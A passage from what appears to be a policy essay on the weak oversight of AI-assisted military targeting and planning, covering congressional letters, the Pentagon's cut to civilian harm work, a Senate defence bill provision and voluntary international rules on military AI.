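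Letters from members of Congress have been more specific. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth on 24 July what formal procedures let analysts report doubts about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. These are good questions, because an analyst in the Minab case and an intelligence officer in the Belgrade case both noticed a problem and neither had a reliable way to stop the strike. Kaine wanted answers by 14 August, but a letter can't compel them. The ten lawmakers who wrote about civilian protection also sent 20 questions.

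Legislation has more force but can still fail, as the civilian harm programme shows. Congress required the protection centre by law, and the Pentagon cut the work anyway. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith told the Army Secretary that the department was breaking the law. To make a requirement last, Congress may need to tie funding to it, for example by withholding part of Maven's budget until the Pentagon reports how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

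National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill that would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to test equipment. The section might improve drone testing, but it would not set out how a headquarters should check an AI-drafted plan. It appears only in the Senate's version of the bill.

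International rules that mention planning software are mostly voluntary. Governments that joined a political declaration launched by the United States in 2023 agreed to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding. Neither is the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI. The European Union's AI Act has legal force, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. An allied staff that plans with AI is therefore bound mainly by the law of war and its own government's rules, neither of which sets a minimum time for reading a plan.
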